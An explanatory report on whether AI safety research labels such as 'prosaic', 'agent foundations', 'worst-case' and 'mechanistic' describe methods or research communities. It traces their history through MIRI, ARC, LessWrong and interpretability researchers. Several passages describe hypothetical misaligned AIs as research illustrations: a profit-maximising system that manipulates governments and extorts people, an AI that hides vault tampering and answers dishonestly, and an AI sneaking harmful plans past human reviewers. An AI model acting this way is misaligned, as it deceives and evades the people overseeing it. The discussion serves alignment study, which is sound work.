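# Methodological labels and community membership in AI safety research

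## The labels, the groups that use them, and the question

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The field is about twenty-five years old and was tiny for most of that time. Its researchers have adopted a few labels for one another's work: "prosaic", "agent foundations", "worst-case" and, more recently, "ML safety". ML stands for machine learning, the family of techniques by which programs learn from data.

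When a researcher says "I do prosaic alignment", a listener may learn something about the work, such as what the researcher assumes about future AI systems and therefore which experiments seem worth running. The listener may instead learn about the researcher, such as which websites she reads, where she trained, and who pays her. The difference has some practical importance for funders. A funder who backs one prosaic project and one agent foundations project has diversified if the labels describe different approaches. If they mostly describe social groups, she may have funded two groups to do similar things, or missed a third group that does the same work under a name she has never heard. Whether any of these approaches is good is a separate question, and people who disagree about it can still agree on what the labels describe.

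### What the four words mean

Prosaic alignment is alignment research that assumes people will build very capable AI with methods much like today's, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano coined the term.

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals and reasoning are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, named the programme. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* describes the aim as "developing the basic conceptual tools and theory" that engineers would later need to build safe systems. The papers behind it, from 2014 and 2015, cover topics such as decision theory, how to reason about mathematical claims not yet proved, and how a machine that rewrites itself could trust its successor.

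"Worst-case" most commonly refers to a standard under which an alignment method counts as a solution only if nobody can come up with a plausible case that breaks it.

ML safety is the broadest of the four labels. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defines it as ML research "aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme events. The paper treats alignment as one of four problems, alongside robustness (withstanding attacks and highly unusual conditions), monitoring (detecting misuse and hidden behaviour) and systemic safety (addressing dangers in a model's wider setting, such as cyberattacks).

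These four labels describe different kinds of things, so one person can claim several. "Prosaic" is a forecast about how AI will be built, "agent foundations" is a subject matter, "worst-case" is a standard for methods to meet, and "ML safety" is an area of machine learning. For instance, a researcher might look for methods that suit ordinary neural networks and require them to survive every plausible counterexample.

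"Worst-case" also means different things to different people. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* uses it for the goal of preventing particularly bad outcomes, which it offers as an alternative to the field's concentration on alignment, whereas the term more commonly refers to a test. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* points out that even within alignment there are several distinct reasons to assume that things will go as badly as possible, and that researchers often conflate them. A listener may therefore need to know whom a speaker works with to understand what the speaker means by "worst-case".

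The standard a group holds also doesn't predict very well what its members work on. Christiano, the researcher most closely tied to the worst-case standard, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), but its researchers now spend much of their time on averages. A researcher at ARC, speaking for himself, describes a plan to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic by calculating from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without waiting for a catastrophe to turn up in tests. So far, ARC's calculations work on average over networks with random weights. A trained network isn't random, and its weights might happen to defeat the calculation. One part of the plan is therefore to treat the trained network as a typical member of some other, better-chosen collection of networks, which would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one. He calls this part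 of the agenda half-baked.

### Who uses them

MIRI is the oldest of the groups. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also created LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, decision-making and AI. The people who gathered there call themselves rationalists, a name unrelated to the philosophical rationalism of Descartes. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that many of today's prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them into the field. LessWrong has a smaller and more selective companion, the Alignment Forum, where existing members have a say in who may post.

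Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. It began with causes such as malaria nets and later made AI catastrophe one of its main concerns. Its best-known funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. According to Transformer, it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to recipients including non-profits, universities and individuals working on the arrival of transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, which makes the article's criticism of the field's small circle of donors more credible. Rationalists, effective altruists and MIRI overlapped heavily from early on. This report uses "the older community" to mean the circles in which worry about AI catastrophe took shape before about 2016.

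University machine-learning researchers are a far larger group, and their careers depend on getting papers accepted at peer-reviewed conferences, chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe". Exceptions included Stuart Russell, an established computer scientist who set up a centre for the subject at the University of California, Berkeley.

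AI companies, most notably OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have their own safety teams. Universities cannot match their pay, their computing power or the access they give some staff to the newest models. Labels for kinds of work are also hardest to apply at these companies. In *What just happened?*, a 2026 history of the field, Richard Ngo recalls that when he joined OpenAI in 2021, his colleague John Schulman argued that WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet, would help with alignment because a model that can look things up should be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project, which by Ngo's account was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Ngo is a severe critic of these companies and is partly working from memory, but his story suggests that work sincerely labelled as alignment can end up serving another purpose.

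The non-profits sit between the companies and the universities. Besides ARC, they include Redwood Research, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and METR, which tests what the newest models can do and began as a project inside ARC. They move faster than universities and have no products to sell. Because American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, most of these non-profits depend on donations from people worried about AI, very often effective altruists.

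The last group is independent researchers, who work alone or in small teams on grants. Alex Altair, for example, recently recruited for a new team named Dovetail. Many newcomers to the field go through training programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with mentors. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and the publication Transformer compares the programme's admission rate to Harvard's.

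### When each group arrived

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first in order to speed AI up. Within a few years the dangers become its subject. It takes the name MIRI in 2013. |
| 2003–2005 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal to ruinous lengths. In 2005 he becomes director of the new Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. |
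| 2009 | Yudkowsky launches LessWrong. |
| Early 2010s | People who hope to build highly intelligent AI for everyone's benefit find posts at DeepMind, with time for alignment research. |
| 2014–2015 | MIRI publishes its agent foundations papers. OpenAI opens at the end of 2015, and around the same time Open Philanthropy becomes active in the field. |
| 2016 | Russell founds his centre at Berkeley. Christiano publishes his essay on prosaic AI. |
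| 2018 | By the autumn the Alignment Forum is running. |
| 2021 | Hendrycks and colleagues publish their list of problems in September. By December Christiano is at ARC. |
| 2022 | The FTX Future Fund, a cryptocurrency fortune's charitable arm, makes large grants and dissolves the same year when FTX goes bankrupt. OpenAI launches ChatGPT. The companies begin to tighten control over what their researchers publish. |
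| 2024 | MIRI announces that policy and public communication now come first. The Future of Humanity Institute closes. |
| 2026 | Ngo argues that the line between alignment research and research that makes AI more capable has lost most of its meaning. |

Independent researchers have no founding date. LessWrong gave them somewhere to publish, and grants from effective altruists later gave some of them a living.

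For its first decade or more, the older community did almost all alignment research, so any word for its methods also described its members. A label could refer to one without the other only after many people from elsewhere took up similar work. Most of the useful evidence about what the labels do therefore comes from the last ten years, and much of it from the last five.

### Method labels and membership labels

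At many American universities, a student will say, "I do a cappella." Literally, this means that she sings without instruments, which anyone can check by listening. Her friends also picture auditions in the first week of term, a group with a pun for a name, arrangements of pop songs, and a crowd of people who all know one another. A monk who sings plainchant every morning also does a cappella in the literal sense, but he would never describe it that way, and nobody who heard him would think of the student scene.

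A *method label* is a word for what a piece of work assumes or what standard it has to meet. Used this way, "a cappella" applies to both the student and the monk. A *membership label* is a word whose use is better predicted by a person's community than by the content of the work. Used this way, "a cappella" applies to the student but not the monk.

"A cappella" accurately describes the student's singing and also marks her as part of a group. Knowing who a singer's friends are would be a better guide to whether she uses the term than knowing whether she sings with accompaniment. A label in AI safety can likewise do both. "Prosaic" may state a real assumption, which some researchers accept and others reject, and still be a word that only people who have spent time on the Alignment Forum would think to use. A university researcher who trains language models to follow human preferences makes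 much the same assumption as a prosaic alignment researcher, but may never have met the term.

Calling a word a membership label is a claim about prediction, not an accusation. Whether the claim is true depends on the word and can change from one decade to the next.

### Three contrasts among researchers

If community does predict the labels, it should show up in where people publish, how they trained and who employs them.

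Some alignment researchers post their findings on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where comments arrive within hours, while others submit them to machine-learning conferences and wait months for reviews. The division isn't sharp, because nearly everyone in machine learning now posts papers online before review, and the companies have their own outlets. OpenAI's team, for example, publishes "informal updates" on its *Alignment Research Blog*. ARC publishes on its own site and then copies its posts to both forums for comment.

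AI safety researchers differ in training, with some coming to the field through rationalist writing and others through a doctorate in machine learning. The interesting cases are people who did both, and programmes like MATS produce more of them every year.

The contrast in employment is between people paid by an AI company and people who work independently, at a non-profit or alone. The line between them is already somewhat blurred because staff move. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the companies whose models it tests. People on both sides have also used the label "ML safety" since Hendrycks and colleagues published under that name. Two of the four were at Berkeley, one was at Google, and the fourth, Schulman, was at OpenAI.

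Christiano has been on both sides of all three divisions. According to *What just happened?*, he was active on LessWrong from 2010, was doing serious alignment research by 2013 and co-wrote several agent foundations papers before he made the case for prosaic AI. Filan (2021), introducing him on a podcast, says he finished a doctorate in learning theory, a mathematical branch of machine learning, in 2017, then went to OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team, and then to ARC. He has since become head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

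Christiano's career is a small piece of evidence that the labels describe methods. He took part in the same forums throughout, but the label for his work changed when the work did. This is only one career, though, and an unusual one, because he coined part of the vocabulary and people who coin a word tend to use it according to its meaning. People who arrived later, when the words were already in use, are harder cases.

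## The view that the labels describe research bets

On this view, a researcher who calls her work "prosaic" has staked part of her career on a claim about the future that could turn out to be false. The best evidence for the view comes from the texts that introduced the labels, which explain what the bets were and in a few places give odds.

### Prosaic: how people will build AI

The "prosaic" bet concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Prosaic AGI is the kind that needs no new idea about intelligence. In his November 2016 essay, Christiano put the chance that people would build it above 10%, but did not predict that they would. He gave this estimate because he knew of no convincing argument against prosaic AGI, and because learning methods with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against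 approaches that require understanding how to think.

Christiano then asked what would happen if somebody did build it. The developers would probably use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and does more of whatever raises a numerical reward. This works well for games, where a program can easily compute the score, but nobody knows how to compute whether an outcome is what people wanted. He imagined an automated company whose software maximises profit. It might sell cheaper widgets than its human competitors, but it might also manipulate governments and extort people. Its shareholders would do well as long as they controlled its computers and the law could restrain it, but both controls would weaken as the software improved.

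Owners could deliberately limit what their systems do, but whoever limited theirs least would have an advantage, and a few defectors might overtake everyone else. Researchers had ideas for aligning such systems, but in 2016 none was developed enough for a programmer to implement. Christiano thought things would probably turn out all right anyway, but that the chance of a disaster was still unreasonably high.

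He gave several reasons for making this case the field's largest focus. Even if AGI turns out to need a new idea, it will probably share many techniques with prosaic AGI, so the work would carry over. Prosaic AGI is also more likely if AGI comes soon. Based on diminishing returns, he guessed that an hour of alignment work is worth about ten times as much if AGI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later.

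Christiano argued that researchers could also start at once, even if the right method depends on details nobody knows yet, such as the overall design of the system. Suppose that each possible design would need a completely different approach to alignment, and that the most likely design has probability *p*. If a researcher assumes the most likely design, her work has probability *p* of being useful, so knowing the right design in advance would speed her up by a factor of at most 1/*p*. With four equally likely designs, she would work on average at a quarter of full speed, which is much better than waiting.

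Some people wanted to wait to work on alignment because they thought nobody could do meaningful work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. Christiano replied that if AGI is prosaic, researchers may already know what it will look like, and building it won't teach them much that makes alignment easier. In that case, he argued, if they don't know how to proceed now, they still won't know when AGI arrives.

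Others, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, and that people needed to understand intelligence far more deeply before they built it. Christiano pointed out that anyone who claims a problem has no solution must rule out every possible solution, including those nobody has thought of yet, and he didn't think the pessimists' arguments came close to doing that. If the pessimists were right, the world badly needed to know. Researchers would be unable to catch up after somebody built AGI, so avoiding catastrophe would require developers to coordinate, and they would probably want strong evidence before agreeing to do so. Trying to align prosaic AGI, and working out exactly why the attempts fail, is a way to get that evidence.

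So someone who gives prosaic AGI one chance in ten can accept the whole argument, just as she might insure her house without expecting a fire. Christiano's condition is about what the developers do, so alignment researchers can still run experiments, prove theorems or do both.

### Agent foundations: what people must understand first

MIRI's "agent foundations" agenda, which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein released in December 2014, was originally titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). MIRI (2016) then announced a second programme, to run alongside the first, on what would happen if techniques similar to present-day machine learning succeeded in creating AGI. The older agenda made no assumption about whether they would.

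In July 2016, MIRI retitled its older agenda "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests" and added a note to the original announcement explaining that the new title would help distinguish it from the newer agenda. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the newer agenda would help more if advanced AI was near and descended fairly directly from current machine learning, while agent foundations made no such assumption about when or how AI would arrive. The papers from 2014 and 2015 that people now call agent foundations papers got that name afterwards.

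MIRI's two research programmes are very strong evidence for the view that the labels describe research bets. The programmes shared an employer, a website and a set of supporters. In August MIRI (2016) listed who would work on what. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy were among those on the older agenda, and Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch were among those on the new one. Because they all belonged to the same community, membership would not have helped anyone guess which label a person's work carried, but knowing what she was working on would have settled it.

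Still, this example covers one organisation in the first months of the label's use, and MIRI had social as well as intellectual reasons for the new programme. When it announced the programme in May, it said the work was more obviously connected to the leading approaches in AI than its recent work in logic and game theory, and would therefore be better suited to collaborations with other researchers.

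The retitled agenda rests on a bet that people need certain theoretical insights before they build smarter-than-human AI. In it, MIRI's Soares and Fallenstein concede that engineers have often built things first and understood them later, but they think this is too dangerous when a mistake could be catastrophic. They expect solutions to the problems it lists to help whether smarter-than-human AI arrives in ten years or in a hundred.

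Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the danger with an experiment from 2002. Two researchers used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation of only the parts that seemed relevant would not have revealed this. A much more capable system could exploit features of the world that its designers had never considered, so Soares and Fallenstein don't think good test results are enough. They want to know precisely what problem a system is supposed to solve and why it should be expected to solve it. Nobody can explain why a particular system should work until it exists, but researchers can start defining the problem today.

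Soares and Fallenstein take chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that works through the tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but with Shannon's description programmers knew what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar description for general intelligence. They would lose their bet if somebody reliably aligned an advanced AI using rules of thumb that nobody fully understood, which they think is unlikely.

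One of the problems on their list is ontology identification. An ontology here is the set of things a model of the world contains. Suppose you want an AI to produce as much diamond as possible, and you define diamond as a particular arrangement of atoms. If the AI models the world in terms of quantum physics, its model may contain nothing that is obviously an atom. You then need a way to identify diamond in a model that doesn't explicitly include it.

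### Worst-case: what counts as success

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate ARC's worst-case standard in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imagined AI that guards a diamond. The AI operates a vault full of sensors and machinery that its owners can't follow. It predicts what the vault's camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, then chooses the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. But the video would look just as good if a thief had replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. An AI that correctly predicts the misleading video must in some sense know about the tampering. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want a way to train it to report what it knows.

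They look for one by playing a game between a builder and a breaker, which goes as follows:

1. The builder proposes a way of training the AI.
2. The breaker describes a situation in which the training might fail.
3. The builder says what an honest AI would do in that situation.
4. The breaker describes a dishonest AI that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's situation is implausible. If the argument works, the breaker needs a new situation, and if it doesn't, the builder needs a new method.

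The builder's first idea is to train the AI on cases so simple that people can be sure what happened, hoping it will also answer harder questions honestly. The breaker points out that this training can't distinguish an honest AI, which translates its own knowledge into human terms, from one that predicts what a person watching the video would say, because both give the same answers on the easy cases. The second AI will call the diamond safe whenever the video would fool a person.

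The builder then asks a human operator to run the vault, to try to fool other people, and to label the results truthfully. An AI that imitates an ordinary viewer now makes mistakes, because the operator may exploit one software flaw in the camera while the viewer is worrying about another. The breaker responds with an AI that imitates a viewer who checks for every flaw a person could think of. This AI passes the training but still fails to report an attack that depends on physics no human knows.

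So the builder has AI assistants teach people the missing physics. The breaker objects that the process that trained the vault's AI may acquire knowledge with far less computation than science can, even with automated scientists. This matters because the authors accept only methods that need little more computation than an unsafe AI would. Finally, the builder proposes that people adopt the best model of the world that training can find, and the breaker replies that this model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. The authors call this obstacle ontology identification, the name MIRI's agenda gave it in 2014, and note that many researchers had described similar problems over the previous decade.

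The breaker doesn't have to show that a failure is likely, but does have to produce a clear one, in which the AI understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. In all these rounds the imaginary AI reasons with a simple network of causes and effects. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that a real AI would be much messier, but argues that such a simple AI is possible and that a method which fails on simple minds is unlikely to work on complicated ones.

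Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to replace it. They also thought it might make research easier, because someone looking for one way an idea could fail can work with a toy example without waiting for experimental results.

Christiano had described the approach earlier the same year in *My research methodology* (2021). He estimates a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody can tell a plausible story of disaster. He uses "plausible" broadly, and some of his own stories are exotic. In one, an AI simulates the physical world in minute detail. He noticed that this was impossible, because the computer running the simulation would be part of the world it simulated. But he found that a more modest version, in which the AI's concepts are merely unfamiliar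 to people, led to the same failure, so he kept looking for a better method.

Although Christiano held this standard, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that experiments were all that mattered. He wanted theoretical and practical work to go on in parallel, and he expected the practical work eventually to be orders of magnitude larger, even if the theory succeeded.

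In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research lists several other reasons for assuming the worst. The simplest is that something is actively working against you. If an AI is trying to get a harmful plan past ten human reviewers, it doesn't help that most possible plans are harmless, because the AI will be looking for the ones that aren't.

Shlegeris warns against confusing the claim about an adversary with the similar-sounding argument that most of the AIs training could produce would be dangerous. A misaligned AI may try to get past your safeguards, but the training process isn't optimized to produce a misaligned AI. If half of the AIs it might produce are safe, you have an even chance of getting a safe one, so the risk depends on how common dangerous AIs are among the possible results. Shlegeris says he confused the two arguments himself until shortly before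 he wrote the post.

He compares a third argument to cryptographers' practice of assuming that someone is reading every message. Usually nobody is, but a method that is secure against an eavesdropper will also work without one. This argument is the closest to ARC's reason.

Another reason is about where effort does the most good. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of a good outcome follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. If the chance is *q*, the slope is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), so a little progress raises the chance about 25 times as much when it is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. A researcher who thinks disaster is likely should therefore work on scenarios that are better than she expects. One who thinks it unlikely should work on scenarios that are worse, so she may adopt worst-case assumptions because she is optimistic.

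Shlegeris also mentions that planners tend to be too optimistic, and that it may be worth guarding against a hundred individually unlikely dangers, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels the training data. The reasons matter because they call for different replies to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. Someone who believes in an adversary should reply that the adversary will seek out far-fetched actions, while someone reasoning like a cryptographer can agree that the scenario is far-fetched and solve the problem anyway.

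### How the bets combine

Since the labels concern different questions, you can accept any of the three bets and reject the others. Projects have combined the bets in several ways.

| Work | How will people build advanced AI? | What do researchers need to understand? | What counts as success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agent foundations agenda (2014) | No assumption | How an ideal agent reasons and pursues goals | A formal account of why the system should work |
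| MIRI's machine-learning programme (2016) | With methods like today's | How to specify goals and limit the harm when the specification is wrong | Several partial safeguards that together justify more confidence |
| ARC's report on latent knowledge (2021) | With machine learning | How to get an AI to report what it knows | No plausible counterexample, at little extra cost |
| Ngo's proposal (2026) | With neural networks | How intelligence works | Deep scientific understanding |

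MIRI is best known for agent foundations, but its machine-learning programme starts from the prosaic case. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the write-up of a MIRI talk to effective altruists, opens by calling it plausible that future AGI will share many qualities with present-day machine learning. MIRI announced the programme six months before Christiano published his essay arguing for the prosaic case, and it thanked him for suggesting many of the initial ideas.

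All three labels fit ARC's report. It assumes that developers will use machine learning, holds its solutions to a worst-case standard, and runs into a problem from the agent foundations agenda. A funder who sorted grants by label would have trouble classifying it.

Ngo makes the most explicit case. In *What just happened?* he says he is excited about agent foundations specifically as a way to align neural networks that developers would otherwise build without understanding intelligence. He thinks Christiano overlooked this possibility by treating alignment as a step that comes after building an AI. In practice, developers apply alignment techniques throughout the process, so a deep theory of agents could shape an AI even if the rest of its construction were routine.

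Different words can also describe the same bet. MIRI compared its two agendas with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who were then at Google Brain. MIRI found that its agent foundations agenda used "domesticity" and its newer agenda used "impact measures" for the same idea, that an AI should change the world as little as possible while doing its job. *Concrete Problems* has a similar topic, "avoiding negative side effects".

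### Rival camps

The main objection is that people don't choose labels by reading definitions. A researcher could in principle be prosaic and do agent foundations, but the two labels often name opposing sides.

The rivalry goes back to Christiano's essay, which associated MIRI with the view that his project was infeasible. Ngo reads the essay as an attempt to steer between two camps that both ended up with reasons to build AGI themselves. One thought that researchers needed more powerful systems before they could do useful alignment work. The other, MIRI, hoped to build AGI on the theory it was developing, as Ngo understands it.

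Ngo also thinks that "prosaic AI alignment" was an extremely poor choice of words. Christiano meant the alignment of prosaic AI, but people can easily read it as a prosaic way of aligning AI. The adjective then becomes an unflattering description of the researcher's work rather than the developer's, and people can apply it to a colleague without making any forecast about AGI.

The forecast has also become less useful for telling researchers apart. Ngo is scathing about what became of prosaic alignment inside the AI companies, but he thinks the forecast has been right so far. He says that AGI is much closer and that nobody has learned anything fundamentally new about intelligence along the way. If most of the field now expects AGI to come from neural networks, "prosaic" in its original sense applies to almost everyone. A researcher who still uses the label to distinguish herself from others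 is probably referring to something other than her forecast.

"Agent foundations" has a different problem in that its method is hard to describe. One essay on the subject is titled *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*. Science tries to explain what people observe, and mathematics derives theorems from axioms that needn't describe anything real. Agent foundations doesn't fit comfortably into either. In one online discussion, a critic characterised the work as reasoning about idealised superintelligent systems. A researcher in the area replied that most of it wasn't, and named five people whose work was different. When the quickest way to explain a field is to list its members, its label already serves partly as a membership list.

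Even standards for success can become associated with particular institutions. In a comment on *My research methodology*, a reader ranked five attitudes to safety, from being satisfied with any story about why a method works to demanding an explicit argument from highly plausible premises. The commenter expected many AI companies to be at the bottom, the better companies with respected safety teams one step up, Christiano in the middle, and MIRI at the top. Christiano saw a spectrum rather than neat divisions, with the top of the scale as a later stopping point in the same process. The commenter's guesses may have been accurate, but they show how readily a reader sorted differences of degree by employer.

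A defender of the research-bets view can accept much of this, because logically independent beliefs can go together for good reasons. MIRI expected its machine-learning programme to be more useful if AI came soon, so someone who changes her mind about timing has a reason to change agendas too. Someone who believes that nobody can safely build a mind they don't understand will favour both deep theory and a demanding standard of proof. Researchers who had never met would therefore fall into clusters that looked rather like camps.

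If the labels describe only research bets, it is harder to explain why Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, still found it necessary in 2026 to point out that a theory of agents could be used to align a neural network. Nothing in Christiano's definition excludes that combination. In Ngo's account, both Christiano and MIRI had implicitly treated a deeper understanding of intelligence as something for building a safe AI from scratch. That is a little unfair to MIRI, which in 2016 assigned half its team to theoretical work on systems like those of the day. Someone choosing between bets should have noticed much earlier that the two approaches were compatible. The compatibility is easier to miss if people associate one label with their colleagues and the other with the people their colleagues argue with.

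## The view that the labels mark membership

People who hold this view can accept every definition in the founding texts. They claim that as a word spreads, listeners come to associate it with particular people, until knowing those people is a better guide to how the word is used than knowing its definition. Nobody seems to have published a study of this change for "prosaic" or "agent foundations". Two researchers have traced it for "mechanistic", a word from a neighbouring part of AI safety, and their account is the best evidence for the membership view.

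### How "mechanistic" changed

Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside neural networks. Some of them call their work mechanistic interpretability, and even experienced people in the area ask what the adjective adds. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, answered that researchers use the term in four ways:

1. In the *narrow technical* sense, it means research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms.
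2. In the *broad technical* sense, it means any research that describes a model's internals.
3. In the *narrow cultural* sense, it means any research that comes from the mechanistic interpretability community.
4. In the *broad cultural* sense, it means any interpretability research at all, especially on language models.

Induction heads, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022, fit the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic". A language model that reads "ABABA" can predict that "B" comes next because some of its components look back for an earlier "A" and others attend to whatever followed it. This is a claim about cause and effect inside the network. A study that only compares a model's answers to different questions isn't mechanistic in either technical sense, because it doesn't examine the model's internals. In the narrow cultural sense, "mechanistic" describes the people who wrote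 a paper, so you may not be able to tell from the paper's methods and results whether the word applies.

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and his team first used it publicly in March 2020. At the time, interpretability mostly meant studying image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a network's decision. Several studies had cast doubt on these maps. Olah has since confirmed that he wanted a word to distinguish saliency work from his team's work, which traced how neurons connect into small working circuits. His team's approach was new in image research and did differ from saliency work, so "mechanistic" started out as a useful method label.

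In 2021 the group, by then at Anthropic, turned from images to language. In slides for a talk, Wiegreffe (2024) dates the group's new series of reports to December 2021. But researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, had been examining the inner workings of language models since about 2016. They had held a workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and their main conference had given interpretability its own track in 2020. They had also studied single neurons and the parts of a model that direct its attention. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the group's methods departed from earlier work on images but continued existing work on language.

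The newcomers did bring a different culture. Many came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, because they believed that language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared their results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, and many NLP researchers didn't know about them.

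Neel Nanda, a leading member of the newer community, avoided a strict technical definition of mechanistic interpretability in his popular 2022 guide to the field. He wrote that it "feels distinct" and attributed the difference to culture, research taste and ways of weighing evidence. Some of his classifications are hard to derive from a method. In activation patching, for example, a researcher copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another and watches how the output changes. Nanda credited this technique to a paper on a model-editing method called ROME. He classed the technique as mechanistic but ROME, which uses it, as not mechanistic.

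A defender of the label could say that ROME's purpose was to edit models, whereas mechanistic researchers want to understand them. But that difference doesn't explain why the community now uses some saliency methods under the name "mechanistic interpretability", a term Olah coined to exclude them.

By 2023 the newer community was publishing at academic conferences, and NLP researchers complained publicly that it kept rediscovering their results. Popular tutorials probably contributed, because their reading lists often began in 2021 or 2022. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed one paper as important but said it ignored about five years of relevant work. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite his complaint as an example of friction between NLP researchers and the mechanistic community. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, has since called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability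 "misguided", according to Transformer. Under Saphra and Wiegreffe's cultural definition, apparently, someone can belong to the mechanistic community and think poorly of mechanistic interpretability.

Then many NLP researchers began to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this to incentives. The newer community had energy, money and a growing supply of students, so professors who wanted to recruit or win grants had good reasons to use its label. By this account, the NLP researchers went on doing much the same work under a new label, whereas Christiano's work had changed when his label did.

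It is unclear how many academics adopted the label. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes the same clash but reports that academics have not broadly adopted "mechanistic". It also gives the newer community's view that detailed mechanistic explanations provided deeper insight into models than the older methods did.

Saphra and Wiegreffe have a stake in this history. Saphra was publishing on the interpretability of language models by 2019, and she has compared academics' wariness of alignment researchers to the suspicion people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. They did discuss the paper with Olah and Nanda, whom they thank. A more serious limitation is that they sorted papers into the two communities by the lead authors' networks and backgrounds, so they can't say how well a researcher's network predicts her use of the word. Their history and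 the inconsistencies they found show that the cultural senses exist, but they didn't try to count how common those senses are. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, had the same suspicion on less evidence. He wrote in 2024 that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

### Is a linear probe mechanistic?

A linear probe can test whether a language model represents the difference between true and false statements. A researcher gives the model a thousand statements, half of them false, and records its internal activations for each one as a long list of numbers *h*. She then looks for weights *w* and a constant *b* such that *w*·*h* + *b* is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. This formula is the probe. If it also sorts statements she didn't use to find it, the activations contain information about truth in an easily readable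 form.

The probe doesn't show that the model uses this information. NLP researchers learned to be careful about this inference because many early probing methods appeared to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher would have to intervene, for example by shifting *h* in the direction of *w* and checking whether the model starts to treat false statements as true.

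In the narrow technical sense, the probe alone is not mechanistic, but the probe combined with a successful intervention probably is. Some researchers want an even narrower definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. The intervention wouldn't meet that definition, nor would induction heads or most of the field's early work, and few people have adopted it. In the broad technical sense, the probe is mechanistic because the researcher looked at the model's internals. The broad cultural sense also includes the probe, along with all other interpretability work.

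In the narrow cultural sense of the term, whether a probing experiment counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on the researcher's community. It counts if she entered the field through MATS and posted her results on LessWrong, but the same experiment is only probing if she trained in an NLP group and presented it at BlackboxNLP in 2018.

In 2026 a LessWrong user warned newcomers that some AI safety terms had changed their meaning. One was "mech interp", the insiders' name for mechanistic interpretability. According to the post, the term used to mean reverse-engineering a network's internal mechanisms, but now covers any technique that uses a model's weights or activations to understand, explain or predict its behaviour. The original kind is now called "ambitious mech interp". A reader who thought it perverse to apply the term to linear probes asked whether anybody did. Another replied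 that people did, and linked to the posters from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026.

The notice counts against the view that "mechanistic" has become a purely social label. It describes the word's broad technical sense, which is loose but concerns what researchers do, and under which an NLP researcher's old probes would also be mechanistic. The posters are weaker evidence than they seem, since people may submit to a workshop because of their method or because they know others who will be there.

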